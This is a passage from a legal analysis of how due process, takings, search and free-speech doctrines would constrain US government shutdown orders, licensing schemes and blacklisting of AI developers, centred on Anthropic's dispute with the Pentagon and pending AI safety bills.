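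The government could answer that the military needed time to replace Claude, but that stopping new uses immediately was still worthwhile. That may justify a quick ban on new contracts. It hardly explains why officials, who planned to keep using the model for months, could not have sent Anthropic the four-page memorandum and given it two days to reply.

Hesai required officials to give a specific reason for postponing the company's reply, and a later three-judge panel cannot overrule it. The two decisions are consistent if the war and the military's direct use of Claude supplied the reason missing in Hesai. But if officials can rely on a war without explaining why notice would do harm, Hesai gives companies very little protection whenever the United States is fighting one. The California ruling is closer to Hesai on this point. The Pentagon's position is stronger on the meaning of the 2018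 law, because Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "adversary".

#### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic argued in its October 13 rehearing request that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The first argument matters to every developer because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, raises the same concern about what now counts as a risk.

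The government argues that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, Foretek reports. The full court had not agreed to a rehearing when Morse wrote about the petition on November 20, and no decision has been reported since. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

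### A sudden order to shut down a model

Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Department stop any model that threatens national security. One Friday evening, the department orders a developer to shut down its newest model within the hour without giving reasons.

The developer would have a protected interest because it owns the weights as a trade secret and has contracts to supply the model, and the order prevents it from using either. If the department also announces that the model is dangerous and the law then bars its sale, the developer can add a stigma-plus claim. It should plead both the property interest and stigma-plus, given what happened to DJI. An order that stopped only foreign sales would be harder to challenge, because nobody has a vested right to trade abroad.

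The government would not owe each company a hearing before making a rule that applied to all of them. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent without hearing each owner. In 1908, however, it had required a hearing for Denver landowners whom the city charged individually for paving a street. An order naming one model resembles the paving charge, so its developer would have a stronger claim to a hearing than a company subject to a cap on the size of everyone's training runs.

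Under Mathews, the developer's interest is large and the risk of error is real, since the developer knows far more about its model than the department does. The department's interest may be even larger, but a hearing need not take months. Officials could send a two-page summary in the morning and read the company's answer that evening, so they would have to explain why they could not wait a day.

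The government can sometimes act before hearing from a company. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize rotten poultry from a cold store before hearing the owner. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors halt a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. In both cases the danger came from a specific source, and waiting would have prolonged it.

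Officials would have a comparable reason to act on an AI model before a hearing if intruders were copying its weights at that moment, or if someone was using it to attack hospitals and the developer could not stop the attack. They would also have one if they had evidence that an employee would send the weights abroad once warned, because the notice itself would cause the harm, as with the yacht.

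The government's reason for acting without first hearing the developer would be much weaker if the model had been on sale for months and rival models could do the same things. It would be weaker still if the release were a month away, because the department could hear the developer before then. General distrust of the company would not be enough under Hesai, though after the September ruling the government would cite any military use of the model to support that distrust.

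The June 2026 order against Fable 5 falls between these examples. The Commerce Department could argue that every hour mattered, because the Amazon researchers had only just found a way past the model's safeguards. But calling Anthropic first would not have tipped off an attacker, and the company could have used the time to test the exploit on weaker models. A court would probably have accepted a brief shutdown followed by a prompt hearing, and might have counted the meeting at the Commerce Department three days later as that hearing.

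When officials act first, the hearing has to follow quickly. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, because the test was good evidence. But it held that the state had violated due process, because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided his appeal. The Pentagon took about three months to tell Anthropic the result of its reconsideration. A developer that waited that long for an answer while its new model stayed offline would have a strong claim under Barchi.

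## What a company gives up by accepting a licence

An American AI developer can release a model today unless officials stop it. Under a licensing law, it would have to apply for permission, wait for approval before releasing the model, and accept the licence's terms, some of which might cover property that the government would otherwise have to pay for.

### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. Amodei offered his own outline on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

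| Proposal | What a developer would need | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | To meet government safety standards and admit evaluators; officials could also limit how fast its models improve | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No approval, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
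| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, safety thresholds, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor | Officials or testers they approve, plus evaluators inside the company |

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and license the companies themselves. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller companies would get their charters from a new federal authority.

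### When approval is an entitlement

Under Roth, due process protects a benefit only if the law entitles someone to it, so a developer's right to a hearing over a model licence depends almost entirely on how the law words the grounds for refusal.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would make those grounds very narrow. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer whose model posed no such risk would have a right to release it, and a strong claim to a hearing if officials disagreed. Its case would be much weaker under the SAFE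 AI Act if the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the Anthropic draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An entitlement has this drawback because developers can go to court to enforce every limit on officials' discretion.

A developer could also argue that owning the weights gives it a right to a hearing, even if it isn't entitled to the licence. Federal appeals courts disagree about the equivalent argument in building permit disputes. Some ask only whether the applicant owns the land, and others ask whether officials had to grant the permit. Most developers would qualify for a hearing under the first test, but few would under the second if the law left officials wide discretion.

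#### Denial and delay

The Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant can have an entitlement. It has given applicants more protection when a refusal keeps them out of an occupation. Nicholas Willner passed New York's bar exam in 1936, but a committee repeatedly rejected him on character grounds, partly because of statements from people he could not question. In 1963 the Court held that he should have had a hearing at which he could confront them. A company could rely on his case if officials barred it from releasing any model, but refusing one model out of several would not shut a developer out of its trade.

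Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the due process risks of an approval scheme "negligible", but advise regulators to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. The timing matters because a developer has spent most of its money by the time a model is ready for release. Nuclear law long dealt with this by requiring one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a company start building a reactor near Detroit before regulators had finally decided whether it would be safe to operate, and the company bore the risk that they would later refuse an operating licence. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a developer with permission to train a model would probably bear the same risk when it sought permission to release it.

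A regulator can also do serious harm by taking too long. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time, and a court can order officials to make an unreasonably delayed decision. But the court cannot normally tell them what to decide, and judges have tolerated delays longer than a model's commercial life. A fixed deadline in the statute would protect a developer better, especially if the law treated a missed deadline as approval. But officials who run out of time may refuse any model they have not finished testing.

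#### Suspension and revocation

A licence holder has more protection. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give the holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health or safety requires otherwise. Officials would invoke the safety exception in most AI cases, since they would usually be acting on a belief that the model was dangerous.

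The developer would then depend on how quickly the agency reviewed its own order. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banking regulators had used to suspend a bank president after a grand jury indicted him, even though he might have had to wait 90 days for a decision on his suspension. An indictment is independent evidence that something is wrong, so a regulator acting on its own disputed test of a model would have a weaker reason to take that long.

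The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" and would reserve emergency orders for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A judge could check whether a model met that standard. Congress could strengthen this safeguard by requiring written reasons within a day or two and by making each order expire unless officials justified it at a hearing within a few weeks.

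Penalties can make a right of appeal useless. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that kept its model running for 30 days while it fought the order would risk up to $600 million. In Ex parte Young (1908), the Supreme Court struck down penalties in Minnesota's railroad laws that were so heavy that no company would dare to challenge the laws in court. Congress could avoid that objection by suspending the fines while a judge considered a prompt challenge, although the judge would need the power to keep the model offline in the meantime.

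Renewal is a weak point in Jayapal's plan. When a company applies in time to renew a federal licence for a continuing activity, the Administrative Procedure Act keeps the old licence in force until the agency decides. But Congress, which would renew the largest companies' charters, is not an agency, so those companies could lose their charters if Congress failed to pass a bill.

### Conditions the government may not attach

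Even an applicant who is not entitled to a benefit has some protection. In Perry v. Sindermann, a Texas college teacher lost his job after publicly criticising his employers. The Supreme Court held that officials may refuse a benefit for many reasons, but not because the applicant exercised a constitutional right. A condition that requires the applicant to give up such a right is unconstitutional.

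The Court had already applied this idea to a business licence. In Frost & Frost Trucking v. Railroad Commission (1926), a company hauled fruit under contract with one customer, and California would let it use the public roads only if it accepted the duties of a carrier serving everyone. The Court held that the state could not impose those duties on the company directly, and so could not make them a condition of using the roads.

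The modern test for property comes from four cases about building permits:

- Nollan v. California Coastal Commission (1987): the Nollans wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house, and the commission demanded a public path across their beach. It said the house would block the view from the road. The Court saw no "essential nexus", or real connection, because a path behind the house would not help anyone on the road to see the ocean.
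- Dolan v. City of Tigard (1994): a shop owner wanted a bigger store, and the city demanded land for a public greenway and a bicycle path. The Court held that the city had to show "rough proportionality" between what it demanded and the harm the bigger store would cause.
- Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District (2013): a Florida agency refused a permit after the landowner would not pay to improve public wetlands miles away. The Court applied the same test to demands for money, and to permits that officials refuse because the applicant says no.
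- Sheetz v. County of El Dorado (2024): a man paid a $23,420 traffic fee to put a prefabricated home on his land. The Court unanimously held that a condition does not escape the test because a legislature wrote it. It left open whether a fee set for a whole class of properties needs as close a fit as a demand aimed at one owner.

These cases help a company only if the government demands something that it would have to pay for taking. An AI developer could therefore challenge a licence that required it to hand over shares, computing time or a copy of its weights. Requiring safety tests or limiting the size of training runs would be ordinary regulation, however expensive.

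#### Do the permit cases reach beyond land?

Courts have not settled whether the permit cases apply to an AI licence. The government would argue that those cases address a problem specific to land, where an official can hold up one owner's project to get a road or a park for free. In 1999 the Supreme Court noted that it had not extended Dolan beyond that setting. Federal agencies also attach detailed conditions to licences for medicines, aircraft and broadcasting, and much of that law would be open to challenge if judges had to measure each condition against the harm it prevents.

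A developer would answer that Koontz relied on the general doctrine and cited the trucking case. A regulator that controls the release of a model worth billions has at least as much leverage as a county planning office. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), a case about access to farms, Chief Justice Roberts also used the nexus and proportionality tests to explain why officials may inspect drug makers and nuclear sites. The developer has the stronger argument, but lower courts may well wait for the Supreme Court to accept it.

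In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The payment did nothing to reduce the risk that the chips would help the Chinese military, so it would probably fail Nollan's test. The government would argue that the companies had no right to those foreign sales. Neither company sued, since a successful suit might have left it without a licence.

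### Trading secrecy for permission to sell

The government's best precedent is Monsanto, where the company lost its claim to data it had submitted after the law specified how officials could use the data. The Supreme Court asked only whether the company knew the conditions and whether they were rationally related to a legitimate public purpose. That test is much easier to satisfy than Dolan's.

Musser describes two readings of this rule. Several intellectual property scholars think that a company has no claim if the statute never promised secrecy, because the company knew the terms when it applied. Others think that requiring a company to give up its trade secrets to get a licence is an unconstitutional condition.

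The scholars disagree about whether permission to sell is a government benefit. In Monsanto the Court treated it as one. Three years later, in Nollan, it held that the right to build on one's own land is not a government benefit, even though owners need a permit. In the raisin case Roberts distinguished Monsanto on the ground that raisins are "a healthy snack", not "dangerous pesticides".

A frontier model that can write cyberweapons is closer to the pesticide. But if banning a product were enough to turn permission to sell it into a favour, Congress could ban anything and demand whatever it liked in return for a licence. A court could avoid that result by looking at what the government demands. It would probably uphold a duty to give regulators test results whether or not it saw the licence as a favour, because the results show how dangerous the model is. An order to publish the weights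 would be much harder to defend, and publication could make a dangerous model more dangerous.

The company must also get something in return. In Valancourt Books v. Garland (2023), the federal government demanded free copies of a small publisher's books, arguing that the publisher owed them in exchange for copyright. But copyright arises automatically, so the publisher got nothing extra for the books, and the D.C. Circuit found a taking. A developer whose model was already lawfully on sale could make the publisher's argument if a new law required it to disclose its secrets without giving it any new permission.

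Musser advises legislators not to promise secrecy. This would protect the government from claims, but it would give developers a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. A better law would promise confidentiality for weights and training methods, list in advance the safety findings that officials may publish, and apply only to information submitted after it took effect. The government would owe developers no compensation if officials kept the promise.

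### Officials on the premises

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Amodei also wants resident evaluators, with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The California rule in Cedar Point let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a per se taking, because the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out. An evaluator stationed permanently at an AI company would be there far longer. Using private evaluators would not avoid the takings problem, since the union organisers were private people too.

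But Roberts made an exception for access that the government requires as a condition of a permit, licence or registration. He wrote that reasonable health and safety inspections should easily pass the nexus and proportionality tests. The nearest model for resident AI evaluators is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at commercial nuclear plants. The exception would fit an evaluator who tested models for dangerous abilities, but not one who also reported on the company's political activities or commercial plans.

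Congress could make Roberts's exception easier to use by requiring frontier developers to register and making access a condition of registration. The MONITOR Act's approval system would provide such a permit, but it relies on independent organisations to do the testing. If the SAFE AI Act instead ordered every developer to admit officials without giving any permission in return, the government would have to argue that the exception covers safety inspections more generally.

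A takings claim over evaluators would probably win little money, because renting a few desks costs little. The greater risk to the developer is what evaluators learn, especially if they later join a rival. Congress could reduce that risk with confidentiality duties and limits on the jobs evaluators may take after they leave.

#### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, could help a developer more than the takings clause, because a court can keep out officials who have no right to search. It protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter the working areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical company without the owner's consent.

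The Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In New York v. Burger (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court allowed this because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise inspections were necessary, and the law told owners to expect inspections and limited when officers could inspect and what they could look at.

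The Court later narrowed the exception in Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), which concerned a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It struck the law down 5–4 because hotel owners who refused could go to jail before any neutral person had reviewed the demand. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which it did not consider inherently dangerous.

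AI development has almost no history of federal regulation, and most of the work is more like office work than mining. But in a 1981 mining case, the Supreme Court warned against relying on history alone, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never fall under the exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses. A licensing law based on evidence of catastrophic risk might be enough to bring frontier developers under that exception.

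Congress could reduce the risk of a constitutional challenge by letting evaluators carry out agreed tests routinely, but requiring an administrative warrant or a reviewable subpoena for anything else, such as employees' messages. Inspectors can get an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if they are following a reasonable inspection plan. An unlimited right to search a company's files at any time would be the easiest part of a licensing law to challenge.

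### Growth limits and waiting periods

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what they use to develop models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on computing power would probably matter more to a developer than resident evaluators would, but it is harder to challenge as a taking because the company keeps its chips. The developer would have to prove a very large loss under the Penn Central factors, and it could not rely on the permit cases because the government would receive nothing.

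Due process offers a better argument. In FCC v. Fox (2012), the Supreme Court set aside penalties against broadcasters because the regulator had not given fair notice that brief swearing and nudity broke its rules. A developer cannot know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so it could be fined for exceeding a capability limit without having foreseen that it would. Letting companies write their own bounds would reduce this problem, provided officials published the standard for accepting them. A cap on computing power would give clearer notice, but developers could still make rapid progress under it with better algorithms. The safest rule would require a developer that reached a capability threshold to stop and report, and punish it only if it continued.

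Amodei's proposed wait is easier to defend. The developer could keep selling the new model and would only have to delay using it to make the next one more capable. Because a fixed period would apply to every company that crossed the threshold, the government would not owe each one a hearing. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, during which it still uses new models for safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A similar exception for research in the law would make the wait look more reasonable.

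According to Mynavi News, the regulator could extend the wait. An extension for one company would be an individual decision, and repeated extensions could amount to a ban. Congress should set a maximum wait and require officials to give reasons and hear the developer before the original period runs out.

### Licensing without a statute

Conner argued in Lawfare in October that the administration already runs a de facto licensing system. The June export-control order showed that officials could take a model off the market, so a developer has good reason to submit its next model to the "voluntary" review. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. Stratfor reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

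The June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order also creates a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory scheme would need. Another voluntary arrangement, the companies' September accord with President Trump, is also becoming stricter. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has now given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

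The Commerce Department could have controlled models more openly. Harvard Law Review explains that a Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of items that need export licences, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. With model weights on the list, developers would at least have known which models needed a licence.

An informal licence is worse for a developer than a statutory one in almost every way. It has no published criteria, so nobody can claim to be entitled to approval. There is also no application, so a court has nothing to order officials to decide. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence to include any "form of permission", so Anthropic might have argued that officials must give it notice before they reimpose the controls they lifted in June. But the export statute exempts the department from the Act's licensing rules too. Froman, in *Myths,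 Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, says there are "few if any constraints" on how far the state can intervene in the companies.

The developer still has one strong argument, that no statute authorises the scheme. No court has ruled on it, because the developers complied and the only customer known to have sued dropped its case. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the present arrangement. The Act would end the argument about missing authority. Whether developers got enough in return would depend on the deadlines, grounds for refusal and right of appeal that Congress included.

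## Speech, retaliation and laws aimed at one company

Some constitutional claims don't require a developer to own property. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions and, with narrow exceptions, from blocking their publication. Two less familiar protections limit the government when it singles out one company.

### Retaliation

The government can refuse to buy from a company for many reasons, but it may not use its contracts to punish speech. A company that sues for retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took action serious enough to deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. In California, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

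Both courts that heard Anthropic's claims accepted that its advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the blacklisting was serious, but they disagreed about why the government had acted.

#### The California finding

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation could not be protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was also taking part in a public debate about how far the government should use AI.

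She found direct evidence of motive in the officials' words. Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Michael's memorandum raised the company's risk level largely because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no mention of Anthropic as a risk until the dispute reached the news. Officials announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before making the formal findings.

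The government said it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin held that the government had to prove this and had not done so. Anthropic's limits on military use had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. The government also argued that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. Lin answered that officials could negotiate privately while making a public example of the company.

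The government has more freedom when it manages its own staff and contractors than when it regulates the public. In a 1996 case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised county officials, the Supreme Court told judges to balance a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. Lin refused to apply that test because the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors went far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would lose even under that test, since many agencies covered by the ban had no role in national security.

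#### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in September, Judge Katsas rejected the claim because he saw no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and read his post as a complaint about how Anthropic did business.

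This timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's general views. It is much weaker evidence about Amodei's February 26 statement, which both refused a contract term and publicly criticised the government, so timing cannot show which part provoked the response. Michael's complaint about the press is better evidence, and it favours Anthropic.

The courts were also judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion that covered the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). A refused contract term could plausibly explain that exclusion, but not easily a ban at every federal agency or a boycott covering contractors' private business.

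Judge Henderson did not reach the speech claim in her dissent. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk a designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Under the majority's reasoning, a company can still criticise the Pentagon, but the First Amendment will not protect it from exclusion if it rejects a term the Pentagon considers essential.

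Speaking out can also weaken a request for emergency relief. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it said that Anthropic had not shown "that its speech has been chilled" during the litigation, MeriTalk reported. A company can win a retaliation claim without having stopped speaking, because the test is whether the government's action would deter an ordinary speaker. But judges considering emergency relief want to see what harm the company will suffer while it waits for a ruling.

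Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the panel overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026). Its California victory has limited effect. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin cancelled the designation before her, made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short pause. But her March order had expressly left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Soon after the August ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. Lawyers told FedScoop that he probably meant the designation under the other statute.

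Retaliation claims are strongest when officials state their motives openly. In 2025, federal judges in Washington struck down presidential orders against four law firms, and those orders listed the firms' clients, lawyers and cases as grounds for punishment. The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic would be harder to challenge this way. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, but the Amazon researchers' discovery gave the Commerce Department a separate reason to act. Officials who have read Lin's opinion may also be more careful not to reveal retaliatory motives in their memoranda.

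### Whether a model is speech

A retaliation claim protects what a developer says about AI. A developer could also argue that the model itself is speech, so that a ban on releasing it needs a much stronger justification. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled exports of strong encryption software under rules originally written for weapons. Three people challenged those rules:

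- Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected expression, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first.
- Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It said the government could still regulate what the code does, and sent the case back for a judge to consider the new rules.
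- Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a disk containing source code from a cryptography textbook. The State Department had allowed exports of the printed book but refused the disk. In 1996 a federal judge assumed that the code was speech and still upheld the refusal, because the rule aimed at the software's function rather than its ideas. An appeals court later sent the case back because the rules had changed.

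"Code is speech" is therefore true, but none of the three won a lasting ruling that the controls were unconstitutional. In 2001 another federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting code for unscrambling DVDs. The court agreed that the code was speech but let Congress regulate its ability to unlock films.

#### Weights

These precedents don't fit model weights well. Unlike source code, which a programmer can read, weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read to learn what a model will do. They look more like object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and the Bernstein panel limited its ruling to source code.

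The developer's best reply is that researchers experiment on weights to learn how models work, and share weights as scientific results. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court also treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down Vermont's limits on selling pharmacy records to drug marketers.

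A court would probably give the publication of weights some protection and apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and its rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing weights that would help people make biological weapons could survive, but a ban covering all large models would be harder to defend unless the government had evidence that less restrictive rules would fail.

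The claim also depends on what the developer wants to do with the weights. A company that wants to publish them can argue that it is communicating with other researchers, but publication ends their trade secret protection. If it keeps them secret, it has a better property claim but hardly communicates anything through them.

#### Outputs and refusals

Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell answers, so a ban on their service would raise the different question of whose speech a model's answer is. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social-media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show under its own rules. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, relied on that case in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others. The groups argued that people at Anthropic chose the values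 and safeguards that shape Claude's answers, and that the Pentagon had therefore demanded that the company change its point of view.

A developer does not choose, or even foresee, most of a model's sentences, which makes it harder to treat them as the developer's speech. In Moody, Justice Barrett doubted that a platform expresses itself in the same way when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. In 2025, in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's answers were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

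Refusals are the developer's best example of its own expression, because it trains them in deliberately. The D.C. Circuit majority described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow "a set of normative principles" and treated that training as manipulation of the product. The same evidence would support a claim that Claude's refusals express the company's views. Neither Anthropic ruling decided this point, and Lin expressly left aside the company's arguments about content and viewpoint discrimination.

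Users may have a simpler claim. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American customer could likewise assert a right to receive a model's answers without proving that the developer is the speaker.

### Banning publication in advance

A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

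A ban on publishing AI research would face this presumption directly, because a paper explaining a training method is ordinary text regardless of what readers might build with it. The most useful precedent for the government is a 1979 order that stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge feared irreversible harm, even though the writer said he had used public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other people had published similar information.

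The government has more power to restrict speech by people who promised secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a penalty against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency review he had agreed to in writing. Researchers with security clearances could face the same restriction. A 1951 law also lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

A licensing rule can be a prior restraint too. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case. The Bernstein panel found that the encryption rules had no such protections, since officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The current export statute bars ordinary judicial review, so it would have similar weaknesses if officials used it to license the publication of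 weights.

The government would reply that it is licensing a dangerous product and that any effect on speech is incidental. It has so far avoided a direct test of this argument. Export rules generally exclude published information, and the rescinded Biden-era controls on model weights did not apply to those already public.

Even a developer with a good argument may struggle to get quick relief in court. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let Defense Distributed post its gun files while its case continued. The court reasoned that the delay would be temporary for the company, but that nobody could recall the files once foreign users had them. A judge could apply the same reasoning to model weights.

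### What the TikTok ruling allows

In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's reason for the law was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The government was concerned that China could use the app to collect personal data on about 170 million Americans.

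Congress also worried that China might secretly shape what Americans saw on TikTok. Laws justified by concerns about content normally face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The Court did not rely on this concern, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. It accepted that Congress had named one company, because TikTok differed from others in its foreign control and the amount of data it collected.

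A Chinese AI company with millions of American users would therefore have a weak speech claim against a similar law. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so the government could easily present a forced sale as data protection.

An American developer is in a much better position. The Court said that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Congress could not point to a foreign adversary's control, and an ordinary privacy law could address concerns about data. If sponsors said they wanted to stop a model from giving "woke" answers, a court should apply strict scrutiny. A law aimed at a model's ability to write cyberweapons would be easier to defend, because the government can argue that it is regulating what the model does.

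### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make a company speak. xAI argues that AB 2013, California's training-data law, unconstitutionally compels its speech, but Judge Bernal found that claim unlikely to succeed too.

Much depends on which test applies. In Zauderer (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. California can argue that the size and sources of a dataset are facts of this kind, like the ingredients of a food.

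xAI has a useful precedent in X Corp. v. Bonta. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made social-media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Those reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. AB 2013 mostly asks for plainer facts, but it does ask why a developer cleaned or modified its data. A company that removed political material might have to explain an editorial choice, so that topic is more vulnerable than a count of data points. A narrow win on it would leave most of the law standing.

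An order to retrain a model would raise a harder compelled-speech question. Apple raised a compelled-speech objection in the iPhone dispute, but the government got into the phone another way and no court decided the point. A developer ordered to remove its safeguards would also argue that the order forced it to build a product that contradicts its stated values.

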